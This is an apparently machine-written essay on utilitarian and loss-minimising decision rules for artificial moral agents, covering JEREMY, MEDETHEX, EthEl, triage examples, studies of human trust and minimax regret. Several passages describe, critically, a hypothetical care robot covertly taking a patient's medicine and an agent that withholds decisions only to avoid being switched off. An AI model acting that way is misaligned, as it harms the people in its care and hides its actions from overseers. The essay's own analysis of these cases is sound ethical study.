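# Utility maximisation and loss minimisation as decision criteria for artificial moral agents

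## What it means to give a machine a utilitarian decision rule

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes choices with moral consequences for people and follows some moral standard in making them. The term covers both robots and pure software, and it does not imply that the machine is conscious or responsible for what it does. One possible standard is utilitarian. The machine estimates how well or badly each available action would turn out for everyone affected, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Engineers often reverse the sign and write the same rule as taking the action with the lowest expected loss.

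Such machines can be simple. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, begins with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird on the carpet and must run it over or steer round it. She then discusses care systems for old people, which raise the question of how long to wait before telling relatives that someone in the flat has not moved for a while. Nobody is operating the machine when it has to choose, so the designer has to settle in advance how it will do so.

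### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Most writers on the subject use a classification from the philosopher James Moor. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. A cash machine, for example, must pay out the right amount and often caps daily withdrawals. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something).

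The relevant distinction for a decision rule is between implicit and explicit agents. A cash machine with a daily cap is an implicit agent, because it protects its customers from thieves without representing theft or protection. An explicit agent would estimate the harm a thief could do and the harm of refusing a customer stranded at night, then compare them. A machine that calculates utilities when it chooses is therefore explicit. The case is less clear when a designer does all the calculations beforehand and installs only a table of the resulting instructions, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) still use the classification in *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field that focuses on explicit agents.

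Moor uses a comparison with chess to argue that it can make sense to talk about a machine's moral decision rule even if the machine lacks consciousness and free will. A chess program lacks both, yet it plays well because it receives the right information about the board and processes it well. He is similarly practical about responsibility, holding that people can regard a faulty robot as the cause of a harm and repair it without praising or blaming it.

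Wandmacher (2016), however, argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that anything weaker than a full ethical agent is not an agent at all. If he is right, the choices belong to the people who built and deployed the device, and they still have to decide whether it should add up well-being, whose well-being to include, and what to do about small chances of disaster. The dispute therefore hardly affects which rule to install, though it matters a great deal for who should answer for a harm. Consciousness is still relevant to whose well-being counts, because a conscious machine might have well-being of its own to include in the sum. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, asks who counts as a person in such a sum, and his list of doubtful cases runs from people in terminal comas to whales and robots.

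### The basic terms

Act utilitarianism is the view that an action is right if no available alternative produces more total well-being. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, describes this view as both very broad and very narrow, because it counts the well-being of every being, anywhere and at any time, including the remote future, but counts nothing else. That an act was a crime, or disloyal, matters only through its effects on well-being. The view requires an agent to choose the best available act, not to produce the best world imaginable. Eggleston illustrates this with an agent who has seven possible acts. He ranks the seven worlds that would result, and the agent may choose the act that leads to the highest-ranked world, or any of the top acts if several tie. This matters when a programmer writes the list of acts, because a machine following this rule cannot choose an act that is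 missing from the list.

To turn this into a calculation a designer needs two sets of numbers. A utility function gives each outcome a number saying how good it is. A probability, between 0 and 1, says how likely an outcome is if the machine takes a given action. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

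Suppose a drone carrying medicine to a patient can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route has a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of a crash worth −50, so its expected utility is 9 − 5 = 4. The slow route is certain to produce an outcome worth 3, so a machine that maximises expected utility chooses the fast one. An error of two percentage points in the estimated chance of a crash is enough to change this choice. If the chance were 0.12, the fast route's expected utility would be 8.8 − 6 = 2.8, and the machine would choose the slow route.

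Loss is a number saying how bad an outcome is. In the simplest case it is utility with the sign reversed, and then minimising expected loss and maximising expected utility always select the same action: the drone's routes have expected losses of −4 and −3, and −4 is the lower. (Some other measures of loss do not mirror utility in this way.)

The definition concerns the well-being an action produces, while the formula concerns the well-being it is likely to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difference with Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly, if actual consequences determine whether an act is right, but she acted rightly if expected consequences do. Utilitarians have defended both answers. A machine has only probabilities when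 it chooses, so every workable version of the rule uses expected utility, whichever answer its designer prefers.

### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Alice's case shows the difference between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that critics who attack the theory for being so hard to apply have confused the two, because a correct account of what makes acts right need not also be a method for choosing them.

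A utilitarian can hold that total well-being decides which acts are right and still advise people not to calculate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two comparisons. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Total return is the measure of a good investment, but the best way to get a good return may be to buy an index fund and stop picking shares.

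Eggleston collects the usual predictions of what would happen if people made every decision by utilitarian calculation. Decisions would be cripplingly slow, and people would resolve uncertain predictions in their own favour. Plans would fail because everyone would expect everyone else to reconsider at each step. Honesty, promise-keeping and friendship would suffer, and total well-being might well fall. Many utilitarians therefore recommend something close to ordinary morality as the procedure for making decisions and keep total well-being as the criterion of right action. Eggleston stresses that a person who follows this advice values honesty for its own sake, not as a shortcut for calculation, and would feel guilty about a lie even when convinced that it would do more good than harm.

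Slowness and self-serving estimates are human failings that a designer can hope to avoid in a machine. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) argue that an ideal program would do the arithmetic strictly, treat people impartially and consider every possible action, so a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person given the same data. The worry about coordination applies more to machines than these two do, because people will find a machine that reconsiders every commitment whenever the totals change as hard to rely on as a person who does the same.

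Unlike a person following their own conscience, a designer chooses the machine's decision procedure from outside, before the machine acts, and can apply the utilitarian criterion to that choice. Two designers who agree that only total well-being matters may build different machines, one that computes expected utilities and another that follows a short list of fixed rules because tests suggest that the rules lead to better results. Conversely, someone who rejects utilitarianism as an account of right and wrong may still install an expected-utility calculation for a task such as allocating ambulances.

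The objection that no computer could predict all the consequences is therefore an objection to a procedure, not to the criterion. The objection that utilitarianism would permit sacrificing one person for the sake of several is an objection to the criterion, and it counts against a particular machine only if that machine's procedure would permit the same sacrifice. Some philosophers question this separation between procedure and criterion. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, thinks consequentialists should prescribe a procedure dominated by rules, but he finds it potentially problematic to do so while denying that rules play any part in what makes acts right. In practice, someone must decide in advance whether a machine is working properly when its rules forbid an act that is right by the designer's own standard.

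### From Bentham's arithmetic to a program

The calculation itself goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, went to the printer in 1780 and reached the public in 1789. Chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists seven circumstances that fix the value of a pleasure or pain:

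- its intensity
- its duration
- its certainty
- its propinquity, or how soon it comes
- its fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- its purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- its extent, the number of people it reaches

Bentham then evaluates an act by adding up, for each person concerned, the pleasures and pains it seems to produce at first, followed by the later pleasures and pains that grow out of those. The balance is the act's good or bad tendency for that person, and he sums the balances across everyone. He did not expect people to do this before every moral judgment, only to keep it in view, so he was already treating the calculation as a standard that people could approximate in practice.

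The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote JEREMY, a program that follows Jeremy Bentham's procedure for calculating pleasure and pain, at least in outline. The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, lists it under 2004. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the user enters an action and the name of someone it affects, then picks one of five grades of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable (2, 1, 0, −1 or −2), and one of three grades of likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total, or all of them in a tie. The team later turned to a theory with several duties.

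JEREMY's input screen simplified the calculation. In its fuller form it has a third factor, duration:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over the people affected

The rule includes four of Bentham's seven circumstances, with extent covered by summing over people. It leaves out propinquity, fecundity and purity. Propinquity is awkward to restore. One method, from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, divides a pleasure's value by the time until it arrives, so that a massage today counts for more than the same massage next year, but a pleasure felt now would then require division by zero.

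Misselhorn's question about the motionless resident is a convenient test case. Suppose a care system notices at midnight that an old man has not moved for two hours. He is probably asleep in his chair, but he may have fallen. The system can phone his daughter, who lives nearby, or wait until morning. His son lives abroad and would hear about either choice. The grades below are invented for illustration.

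| Action and person | Intensity | Probability | Product | Days | Product × days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone: resident, woken for nothing | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Phone: daughter, loses a night's sleep | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Phone: son, glad that someone checked | +1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| **Phone: total** | | | **−1.1** | | **−1.1** |
| Wait: resident, on the floor until morning | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 10 | −4.0 |
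| Wait: daughter, distressed | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 5 | −1.0 |
| Wait: son, distressed | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 5 | −1.0 |
| **Wait: total** | | | **−0.8** | | **−6.0** |

The system waits if durations are left out, because −0.8 is better than −1.1, but it phones if they are included, because phoning then scores much better. The only difference between the two columns is whether the calculation counts how long the effects last; the people and the night are the same.

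The probabilities deserve as much suspicion. The lowest grade JEREMY accepts is 0.2, and a fall may be much less likely than that. If p is the chance of a fall, the total for waiting is −(20p + 5p + 5p) = −30p, which equals −1.1 when p is a little under 4 per cent. Below that figure the system should wait after all, but a user limited to three grades cannot enter it. (Nor can the user enter a certainty, since the top grade is 0.8.)

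The program also takes only one estimate per person for each action. Phoning might wake the old man for nothing, or it might get him off the floor within the hour, but the table has room for only one of these outcomes. The expected-utility formula requires both, each with its own probability. Adding up expected utilities person by person is sound, however, as long as total utility is a plain sum over people. The three bad results of waiting all come from the same fall, so they would happen together or not at all, but the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the parts depend on each other. A designer who wants to give extra weight to a disaster that strikes everyone at once also needs the probability of the harms occurring together.

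### Choices that follow one another

JEREMY ranks single actions, whereas a care system chooses repeatedly through the night. Computer scientists usually model step-by-step choice as a Markov decision process, which has states (asleep in the chair, on the floor), actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A transition probability is the chance that a given action leads from one state to another, and a reward is a number the system receives after an action. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards are often scaled down, much as Bentham's propinquity would suggest. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so a promise made yesterday has no influence on the choice unless the designer records it in the state.

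In reinforcement learning, a system learns its policy from the rewards it receives. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that this technique brings a crude hedonistic act utilitarianism into AI without anyone declaring it. The two are alike in form, since both add up numbers and seek the largest total, but a reward is whatever number the designer assigns. A program rewarded for winning at chess is not maximising anyone's pleasure, and a designer can also penalise lies regardless of their effects. A learning system is utilitarian in substance only if its rewards track the well-being of everyone its actions affect.

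### The order of a designer's decisions

Gips listed what a robot of this kind would need: ways to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict their results and evaluate those results. He placed the ethics in the evaluation, which he wrote as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ measures how well person i fares and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. Equal weights give classic utilitarianism, a weight of 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else gives egoism, and higher weights for the badly off are one response to the charge that utilitarianism is unjust. The care example suggests that the other parts involve ethical choices too, since a list of actions that omits "ring the resident's own phone first", or a probability scale that stops at 0.2, can decide the outcome before any evaluation begins.

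The designer first decides whether the machine should run a utilitarian calculation at all, or whether some other procedure would serve people better. If it should, she has to say what counts as a loss and what to measure it against. She then decides how to handle risk, either by counting only the average result or by giving extra weight to the worst cases and the people who bear them. Only then can she write the utility function in detail, with its scales, its durations and its list of whose well-being counts. After that she chooses between computing the best action from a model and training a system to find it, and adds any limits the machine must keep to even when breaking them would give a better total. Finally, she checks the rule and its numbers, and then the machine's behaviour. In practice she will repeat some of this work, since a test that reveals a bad decision may send her back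 to any earlier step. The order still matters, because a faster computer would have reached the same wrong answer about the old man.

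## Deciding whether a machine should follow a utilitarian rule

Before choosing any numbers, a designer has to decide whether the machine should add up well-being at all. Supporters mostly argue that a utilitarian rule suits a computer well, while critics mostly object to what the rule would allow a machine to do to people.

### A verdict in every case

Anderson and colleagues apply four tests to ethical theories. A theory must never imply that the same act is both right and wrong, must give an answer in every dilemma, must be possible for people to follow, and must agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. In their judgment, hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure, can pass all but the last. A machine also has the advantage of doing the arithmetic strictly and impartially. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents* makes the broader claim that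 how an agent should decide depends on its capacities, so some machines should use methods that would be wrong for a human.

In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) gives the most weight to completeness, the ability to give an answer in every dilemma. He imagines two self-driving cars side by side on a crowded motorway, car A with five occupants and car B with one. A human-driven car careers towards A. Whether A brakes, accelerates or does nothing, at least five people are likely to be seriously harmed. But the two self-driving cars can communicate, and if B drives off the road, A can swerve into the gap. Both follow the same consequentialist rule, so B leaves the road and its passenger is harmed. The plan depends on both cars sharing the rule, because a car whose maker had promised always to protect its own occupant would stay in its lane.

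Della Foresta compares a utilitarian machine with a Kantian one, which would check whether everyone could consistently act on a rule before following it. He finds the Kantian idea promising but rejects it because such a machine has no way to rank two rules that conflict. It might stop and call for help, or ignore the conflict and carry on, and either could be disastrous with no human in charge. A machine that maximises a single quantity does not have this problem. He answers the objection that it would need to know everything by arguing that people manage to be consequentialists with less information than a machine would have.

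However, completeness is less valuable than it seems, because a car that always took the first option in alphabetical order would never get stuck either. The utilitarian car avoids conflict only because someone has already decided how much a broken promise or a violated right counts against a life saved, and in the simplest version of the rule, neither counts at all.

Caspar Oesterheld, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, gives a technical and a moral argument for building machines that judge actions only by their results. The technical argument is that other kinds of ethics rely on distinctions that nobody has defined precisely enough for an arbitrary machine, such as between direct and indirect consequences, or between causing a death and allowing it. People draw these lines by thinking in causal chains and neglecting the distant links, and an AI might not represent the world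 that way. The moral argument is that the people a machine affects do not care about its motives. Oesterheld compares a powerful AI to a thunderstorm, which nobody judges by its intentions. Even an engineer who believes in strict duties might build such a machine, since most accounts of human duty contain no rule about what machines to build.

The technical argument is strongest against a general-purpose system, because in a narrow field such as medicine, designers have written down duties precisely enough for a program to use. The moral argument leaves out the fact that victims care how they came to be harmed. The passenger in car B may accept that accidents happen and still object that two cars coordinated to sacrifice her.

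### Preferences in place of pleasure

Oesterheld chooses preference utilitarianism, under which the machine should satisfy preferences, giving more weight to stronger ones, rather than produce pleasure. He thinks it can answer a common kind of objection, that a machine consistently applying some principle would bring about an outcome nobody wants, such as dictatorship or killing people for their organs. A machine that satisfies preferences will not bring about an outcome that nobody wants. It might even follow something like a set of duties if people would rather it did not behave like a consequentialist.

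This works if nobody wants the outcome, but in the hard cases somebody does. Suppose that five patients each want to live with a strength of 10, and so does the healthy man whose organs could save them. Killing him satisfies preferences worth 50 and frustrates one worth 10, so the machine spares him only if everyone else's objections add up to more than 40. If he lives in a town of 10,000 people who each object with a strength of 0.005, their objections total 50 and the machine spares him. With only 5,000 such people the total is 25 and it kills him, whereas a right not to be killed would protect him in both towns.

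### Rights, desert and special obligations

The organ case is the standard example of how utilitarianism can conflict with individual rights. Utilitarianism can also conflict with desert, because what people deserve depends on what they have done, whereas a utilitarian calculation includes only future consequences. It therefore provides no basic reason to rescue the victim of a drunk driver before the driver. Special obligations, which are duties owed to a particular person because of a promise, a relationship or a job, count in the calculation only so far as honouring them raises total utility.

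These conflicts all stem from what philosophers call the separateness of persons. Someone can sensibly accept a painful operation to live longer, because the same person has both the pain and the benefit. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism applies this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were a single person.

Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, asks which objections to utilitarianism still hold when the agent is a robot. He first argues that the philosopher Bernard Williams's integrity objection does not. Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who saves his wife because he thinks morality permits it in such situations. Williams thought this man had "one thought too many". He believed that a theory that demands impartial justification cuts people off from the commitments that give their lives meaning,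 and so attacks their integrity. Grau finds this objection powerful when applied to people, but a robot's makers largely decide its commitments and can build one with no personal projects to give up. He adds that it may be wrong to give a robot such projects and then require it to set them aside.

Grau then considers the people a robot's actions affect. Someone killed for his organs suffers the same violation whether the surgeon is a human or a robot, and no change to the robot's design can remove it. He concludes that designers should not build robots that act as utilitarians towards people. He also thinks a utilitarian robot would be an unsuitable adviser to people whose acts affect others.

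Grau reaches a different conclusion about how robots should treat one another. The complaint about separateness applies only to separate individuals, and he doubts that every robot would be one in the relevant sense. A robot that could feel but had no strong sense of self would be much like many animals, for which he thinks something close to utilitarian treatment is reasonable. In his view, such robots should sacrifice one robot for several others if that produces more good, and people may treat them on the same basis. A robot with a psychology like a human's would be entitled to the protection that people have. Grau admits that he cannot say exactly what individual identity requires, so it is hard to tell which robots would have it.

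His argument about victims supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. It shows that a machine must not sacrifice unwilling people to benefit others, but not that a machine does wrong by counting lives when it can reach only one of two groups of strangers. His argument about integrity leaves some special obligations in place. A robot has no wife, but it may have a patient, and if a hospital has told her that the robot is there to look after her, she has a claim on it whether or not it has feelings for her.

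### Several duties in place of one

The Andersons gave up on utilitarianism because it failed their last test, agreement with expert intuition. They thought that any theory with a single absolute principle, including Kant's, would fail to capture how obligations conflict. They turned to W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. He separated doing good from avoiding harm, which utilitarianism combines in one total, and made avoiding harm the stronger duty, which explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

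Ross left conflicts between duties to the agent's intuition. The Andersons concede that without a better procedure his theory could fail all four of their tests, and that people could use it to rationalise whatever they wanted. They therefore collected dilemmas on which ethicists agree and used machine learning to extract a principle from them. Their program MEDETHEX deals with one type of dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Four of the 18 possible cases were enough for the program to learn a principle that covered the rest.

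One training case shows how far this is from adding up welfare. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. On the Andersons' scale, which runs from −2 for a serious violation of a duty to +2 for full satisfaction, the options score as follows.

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
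| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 |

By simple addition, trying again scores five points higher. The Andersons say the worker should accept the refusal, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. They judged fixed weights too crude to capture how the duties relate. The program learned the principle that a worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would also involve either some harm or a serious loss of benefit.

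A program that learns from experts gives incomplete guidance, because it can learn only from cases on which the experts agree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) think this matters less for machines, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another.

### Welfare that is good enough

Some utilitarians have tried to answer the objections without giving up the principle of utility. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (Lucas and Comstock, 2015) argues that a mature artificial agent should have one duty, to satisfice expected welfare, which means choosing an option that is good enough, whether or not it is the best. It defines "good enough" as an overall gain in happiness for some people without causing anyone unhappiness.

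They develop the view through EthEl, the Andersons' eldercare robot, which reminds a patient to take her medicine and decides when to report a refusal. Each option receives three numbers, for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. An hour after the patient, Edith, has missed a dose that can safely wait, a reminder scores (0, 0, −1) and silence scores (0, 0, 2). Lucas and Comstock add the numbers and get −1 against 2, so EthEl says nothing. As the danger grows, the score for a reminder rises to (1, 1, −1) and then to (2, 2, −1), which adds up to 3, and EthEl speaks. (Their addition simplifies the Andersons' method, and in the antibiotic case it would give the wrong answer by the Andersons' own standard.)

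Lucas and Comstock would eventually replace EthEl with HedonMed, an imagined agent. HedonMed would respect Edith's autonomy because control over her life makes her happier, and would override her decisions on the rare occasions when her welfare required it. When it lacked the time or information to finish a calculation, it would fall back on ordinary moral rules. They follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished everyday thinking by rules from critical thinking by utility. HedonMed would start with values close to EthEl's and might move away from them as it learned.

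Taken strictly, Lucas and Comstock's definition of "good enough" answers the organ objection, because the donor would lose his life. It also leaves the agent no option when every choice makes someone lose something, as on Della Foresta's motorway. But they do not keep to this definition. They end by giving the agent only the duty to produce the greatest good, which is the maximising rule again and permits the killing. They also say that HedonMed should withhold any decision so inhumane in people's eyes that they would switch it off. This avoids the objection without answering it, because the agent would hold back only until opinion changed.

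### Rules first and a calculator second

In *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Bauer (2020) defends another design based on Hare's two levels. Bauer's agent consults its moral rules first. It uses a utility calculator only when the rules do not settle what to do and it has enough time and information for a definite answer. It then saves the result as a new rule. Lucas and Comstock give priority to the calculation and treat rules as a stopgap. If both machines had a rule against killing patients for their organs, only Lucas and Comstock's would go on to check whether an exception would increase utility.

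Bauer's design is therefore much safer in familiar situations. It also benefits from practice, as a person of good character does, because the rules it acquires become settled dispositions. But the principle of utility still justifies every rule, and the agent calculates utility when no rule applies. In an unfamiliar case where sacrificing someone gives the best total, the agent would choose the sacrifice and could then store that choice as a rule. The design avoids the objection from rights only where its designers anticipated the right in question.

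Bauer discusses Hooker's related worry that people would lose confidence in a set of rules if a utility calculation settled conflicts between them. He replies that a definite way to resolve conflicts could increase confidence. That seems plausible when two minor scheduling rules conflict, but much less plausible when one of the rules protects a patient's life.

Oesterheld sees a dilemma for any set of rules with a utilitarian justification. If the machine drops a rule whenever breaking it would do more good, it is in effect an act utilitarian. If it keeps to the rule regardless, it sometimes knowingly produces a worse result. A designer who takes rights seriously should accept the worse result in those cases, but then needs a reason for the rule other than its usefulness.

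### How people judge utilitarian machines

Early experiments suggested that people hold robots to a more utilitarian standard than humans. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that participants thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and far fewer called the sacrifice wrong when a robot made it. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found in three further studies in 2016 that people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed humans more for acting.

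Other experiments produced different results. Komatsu and colleagues found no difference in how people judged humans and robots, and *Humans, machines, and double standards?* lists several studies of road accidents in which people wanted both to make the same choice.

The eight experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 participants in total, used a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident, and a survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. This is evidence that people expect machines to consider what people deserve, and it suggests that the earlier results may partly reflect a dislike of robots that do nothing, not only a wish for them to maximise lives saved. People seem to give humans more freedom. *Moral Uncanny Valley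 revisited* notes that participants accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. They also accepted a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not a machine's.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies of trust in machines that give moral advice, with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas and then saw advice from either human or AI advisers, with the same justifications in both conditions. They trusted the AI advisers less (standardised effect 0.12) and were less willing to rely on them in future (0.25). The paper classes an effect of 0.3 as small to medium.

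Support for the sacrifice and trust in utilitarian advisers both depended strongly on the kind of dilemma. When the death of one person was a side effect of saving others, as in redirecting poisonous gas, 70 per cent of participants favoured the sacrifice and utilitarian advisers won more trust. When the death was the means, as in smothering a crying baby to hide a group from soldiers, only 42 per cent favoured it and utilitarian advisers lost trust. The interaction between type of advice and type of dilemma had an effect size of 0.58. After controlling for whether participants agreed with the advice, trust in non-utilitarian advisers was slightly higher in both kinds of dilemma (0.09).

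A second study, with 1,030 people, included choices about helping, such as whether to volunteer for a housing charity or spend the week with a lonely mother recovering from an operation. Only 22 per cent took the utilitarian side on these, against 45 per cent on the sacrificial dilemmas. Participants again trusted AI advisers less than human ones (0.29), and utilitarian advisers less than others (0.42). Non-utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from an AI, so they expected machines to be utilitarian but didn't trust them more for it. In the sacrificial dilemmas, after controlling for agreement, utilitarian advice reduced trust in AI advisers less than it did in human ones.

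Tone may matter too. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that participants in an experiment attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding chatbot than to a warm one when the stakes were high, particularly if it gave a utilitarian recommendation. When the stakes were low, they trusted the warm one more.

None of this settles whether a utilitarian machine would be right. Myers and Everett's participants trusted an adviser less when they thought it was an AI, but whether someone should redirect the gas does not depend on who recommends it. People's opinions are also easy to change. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the chatbot's advice changed people's views on sacrificing one life to save five, even without an argument. A company could therefore make its machine's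 choices more acceptable to people by having it recommend them often enough.

Acceptance still matters in practice, because a care robot does patients no good if they refuse to have it in their homes. A preference utilitarian also has to count people's dislike of a machine's decisions among the preferences the machine should satisfy. Even the Andersons' appeal to expert intuition gives only limited evidence of correctness. Experts have thought about the cases for longer than most people, but a convinced utilitarian will say that the experts' intuitions need correcting.

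### Triage among strangers and care for one patient

The utilitarian rule is easiest to defend when a machine shares out help among strangers. Suppose a rescue drone can reach either a school or a farmhouse before a flood does, and anyone it doesn't reach will die. Each of the three people at the school would have a 0.6 chance of surviving if the drone came, and the one person at the farmhouse would have a 0.9 chance. Flying to the school saves 1.8 people on average, and flying to the farmhouse saves 0.9. Nobody has a prior claim on the drone, and it does not use anyone as a means of saving the others. All four would also have had reason to agree to the rule before they knew which of the four they would be, because someone equally likely to be any of them has a 0.45 chance of surviving if the drone goes to the school and a 0.225 chance if it goes to the farmhouse.

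A care robot could face a choice with the same numbers. Its patient has a course of medicine that gives her a 0.9 chance of surviving an illness. Three neighbours with the same illness would each have a 0.6 chance if the robot divided the medicine among them, and nobody survives without it. The expected number of survivors is again 1.8 if the robot divides the medicine and 0.9 if it does not. But the medicine is hers, she has refused to give it up, and the robot's job is to look after her. A utilitarian can reply that patients would stop trusting care robots that took their medicine, and that this loss of trust should be counted. The reply may well protect her in most cases, but it fails if the robot can take the medicine without anyone finding out.

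Even among strangers, the designer has to choose what to count. Grau discusses a scene in the film *I, Robot* in which a robot saves a man with a 45 per cent chance of survival rather than a girl with an 11 per cent chance. If only lives count, the robot chose correctly. If years of life count, it should have tried to save the girl, provided she stood to gain more than about 4.1 times as many years as the man (0.45 ÷ 0.11). If one of the people in danger caused the accident, the designer also has to decide whether to consider what each person deserves.

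Many machines will face some choices that suit a utilitarian rule and others that do not. A hospital robot with thirty patients could reasonably use expected utility to decide whom to visit first, while having no authority to override a competent patient's refusal of treatment.

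## Defining loss and relating it to utility

If a designer defines loss as the negative of utility, she can use either one without changing what the machine does. The choice can change the machine's behaviour if she defines loss differently, for example as the worst that could happen or the harm the machine does to someone.

### Loss, utility and regret

When loss is utility with the sign reversed, an action's expected loss is −EU, so the medicine drone chose the same route under either rule. The choice also stays the same if the designer adds a constant to every loss to avoid negative figures, or multiplies every loss by a positive constant.

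Regret is the gap between what an action yields and what the best available action would have yielded in the same circumstances. The regret of action a in state s of the world is

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − (lowest loss available in s)

and averaging over the states gives

expected regret of a = expected loss of a − Σ P(s) × (lowest loss available in s)

Because the last term is the same for every action, expected regret is expected loss minus a constant, and the same action minimises both. The argument holds only if the machine's choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. If a ringing phone might make an old man get up and fall, the designer has to define the states differently, for example by whether he would fall if the phone rang.

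Suppose the care system estimates a 0.1 probability that the motionless old man has fallen. It can wait, call an ambulance, or send a neighbour who has a key. Each pair below gives invented losses, first for the case where he is asleep and then for the case where he has fallen.

| Action | Losses | Expected loss | Worst loss | Regrets | Expected regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
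| A: wait | 0, 10 | **1.0** | 10 | 0, 6 | **0.6** | 6 |
| B: ambulance | 4, 4 | 4.0 | **4** | 4, 0 | 3.6 | 4 |
| C: neighbour | 1, 5 | 1.4 | 5 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | **1** |

The lowest available loss is 0 if he is asleep and 4 if he has fallen, so each option's expected regret is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 below its expected loss. A system that minimises either expected loss or expected regret therefore waits. A system that minimises the worst loss calls the ambulance, because the loss from doing so is never more than 4. A system that minimises the worst regret sends the neighbour, because the loss from doing so is never more than 1 above the lowest available. The rule of minimising the worst loss (minimax loss) is named after the statistician Abraham Wald, and minimax regret is named after Leonard Savage.

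### Choosing a rule when the probabilities are unknown

Neither minimax rule uses the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. This ignores useful information if the figures come from a thousand recorded nights, but it is an advantage if somebody made them up. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, list the usual decision rules according to what the designer knows. Expected utility needs a probability for each state, while the minimax rules need none. A designer who has only a set of plausible probabilities can choose the action with the highest worst-case expected utility across that set.

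Minimax loss guarantees an upper limit on the loss. It suits a machine facing an opponent, such as a hacker, who will look for its weak point, and choices where nobody could recover from a loss above a certain size. Its drawback is that only the worst case counts. The care system would call an ambulance every night even if the old man fell once in a century. It would still do so if sending the neighbour gave a loss of 0 when he was asleep and 4.1 when he had fallen.

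Minimax regret leaves out losses that nobody could have prevented. If the old man has fallen, a loss of 4 is unavoidable, so the system's regret is only the loss above 4. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the rule for elected decision-makers who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and a care company answering to a bereaved family is in much the same position.

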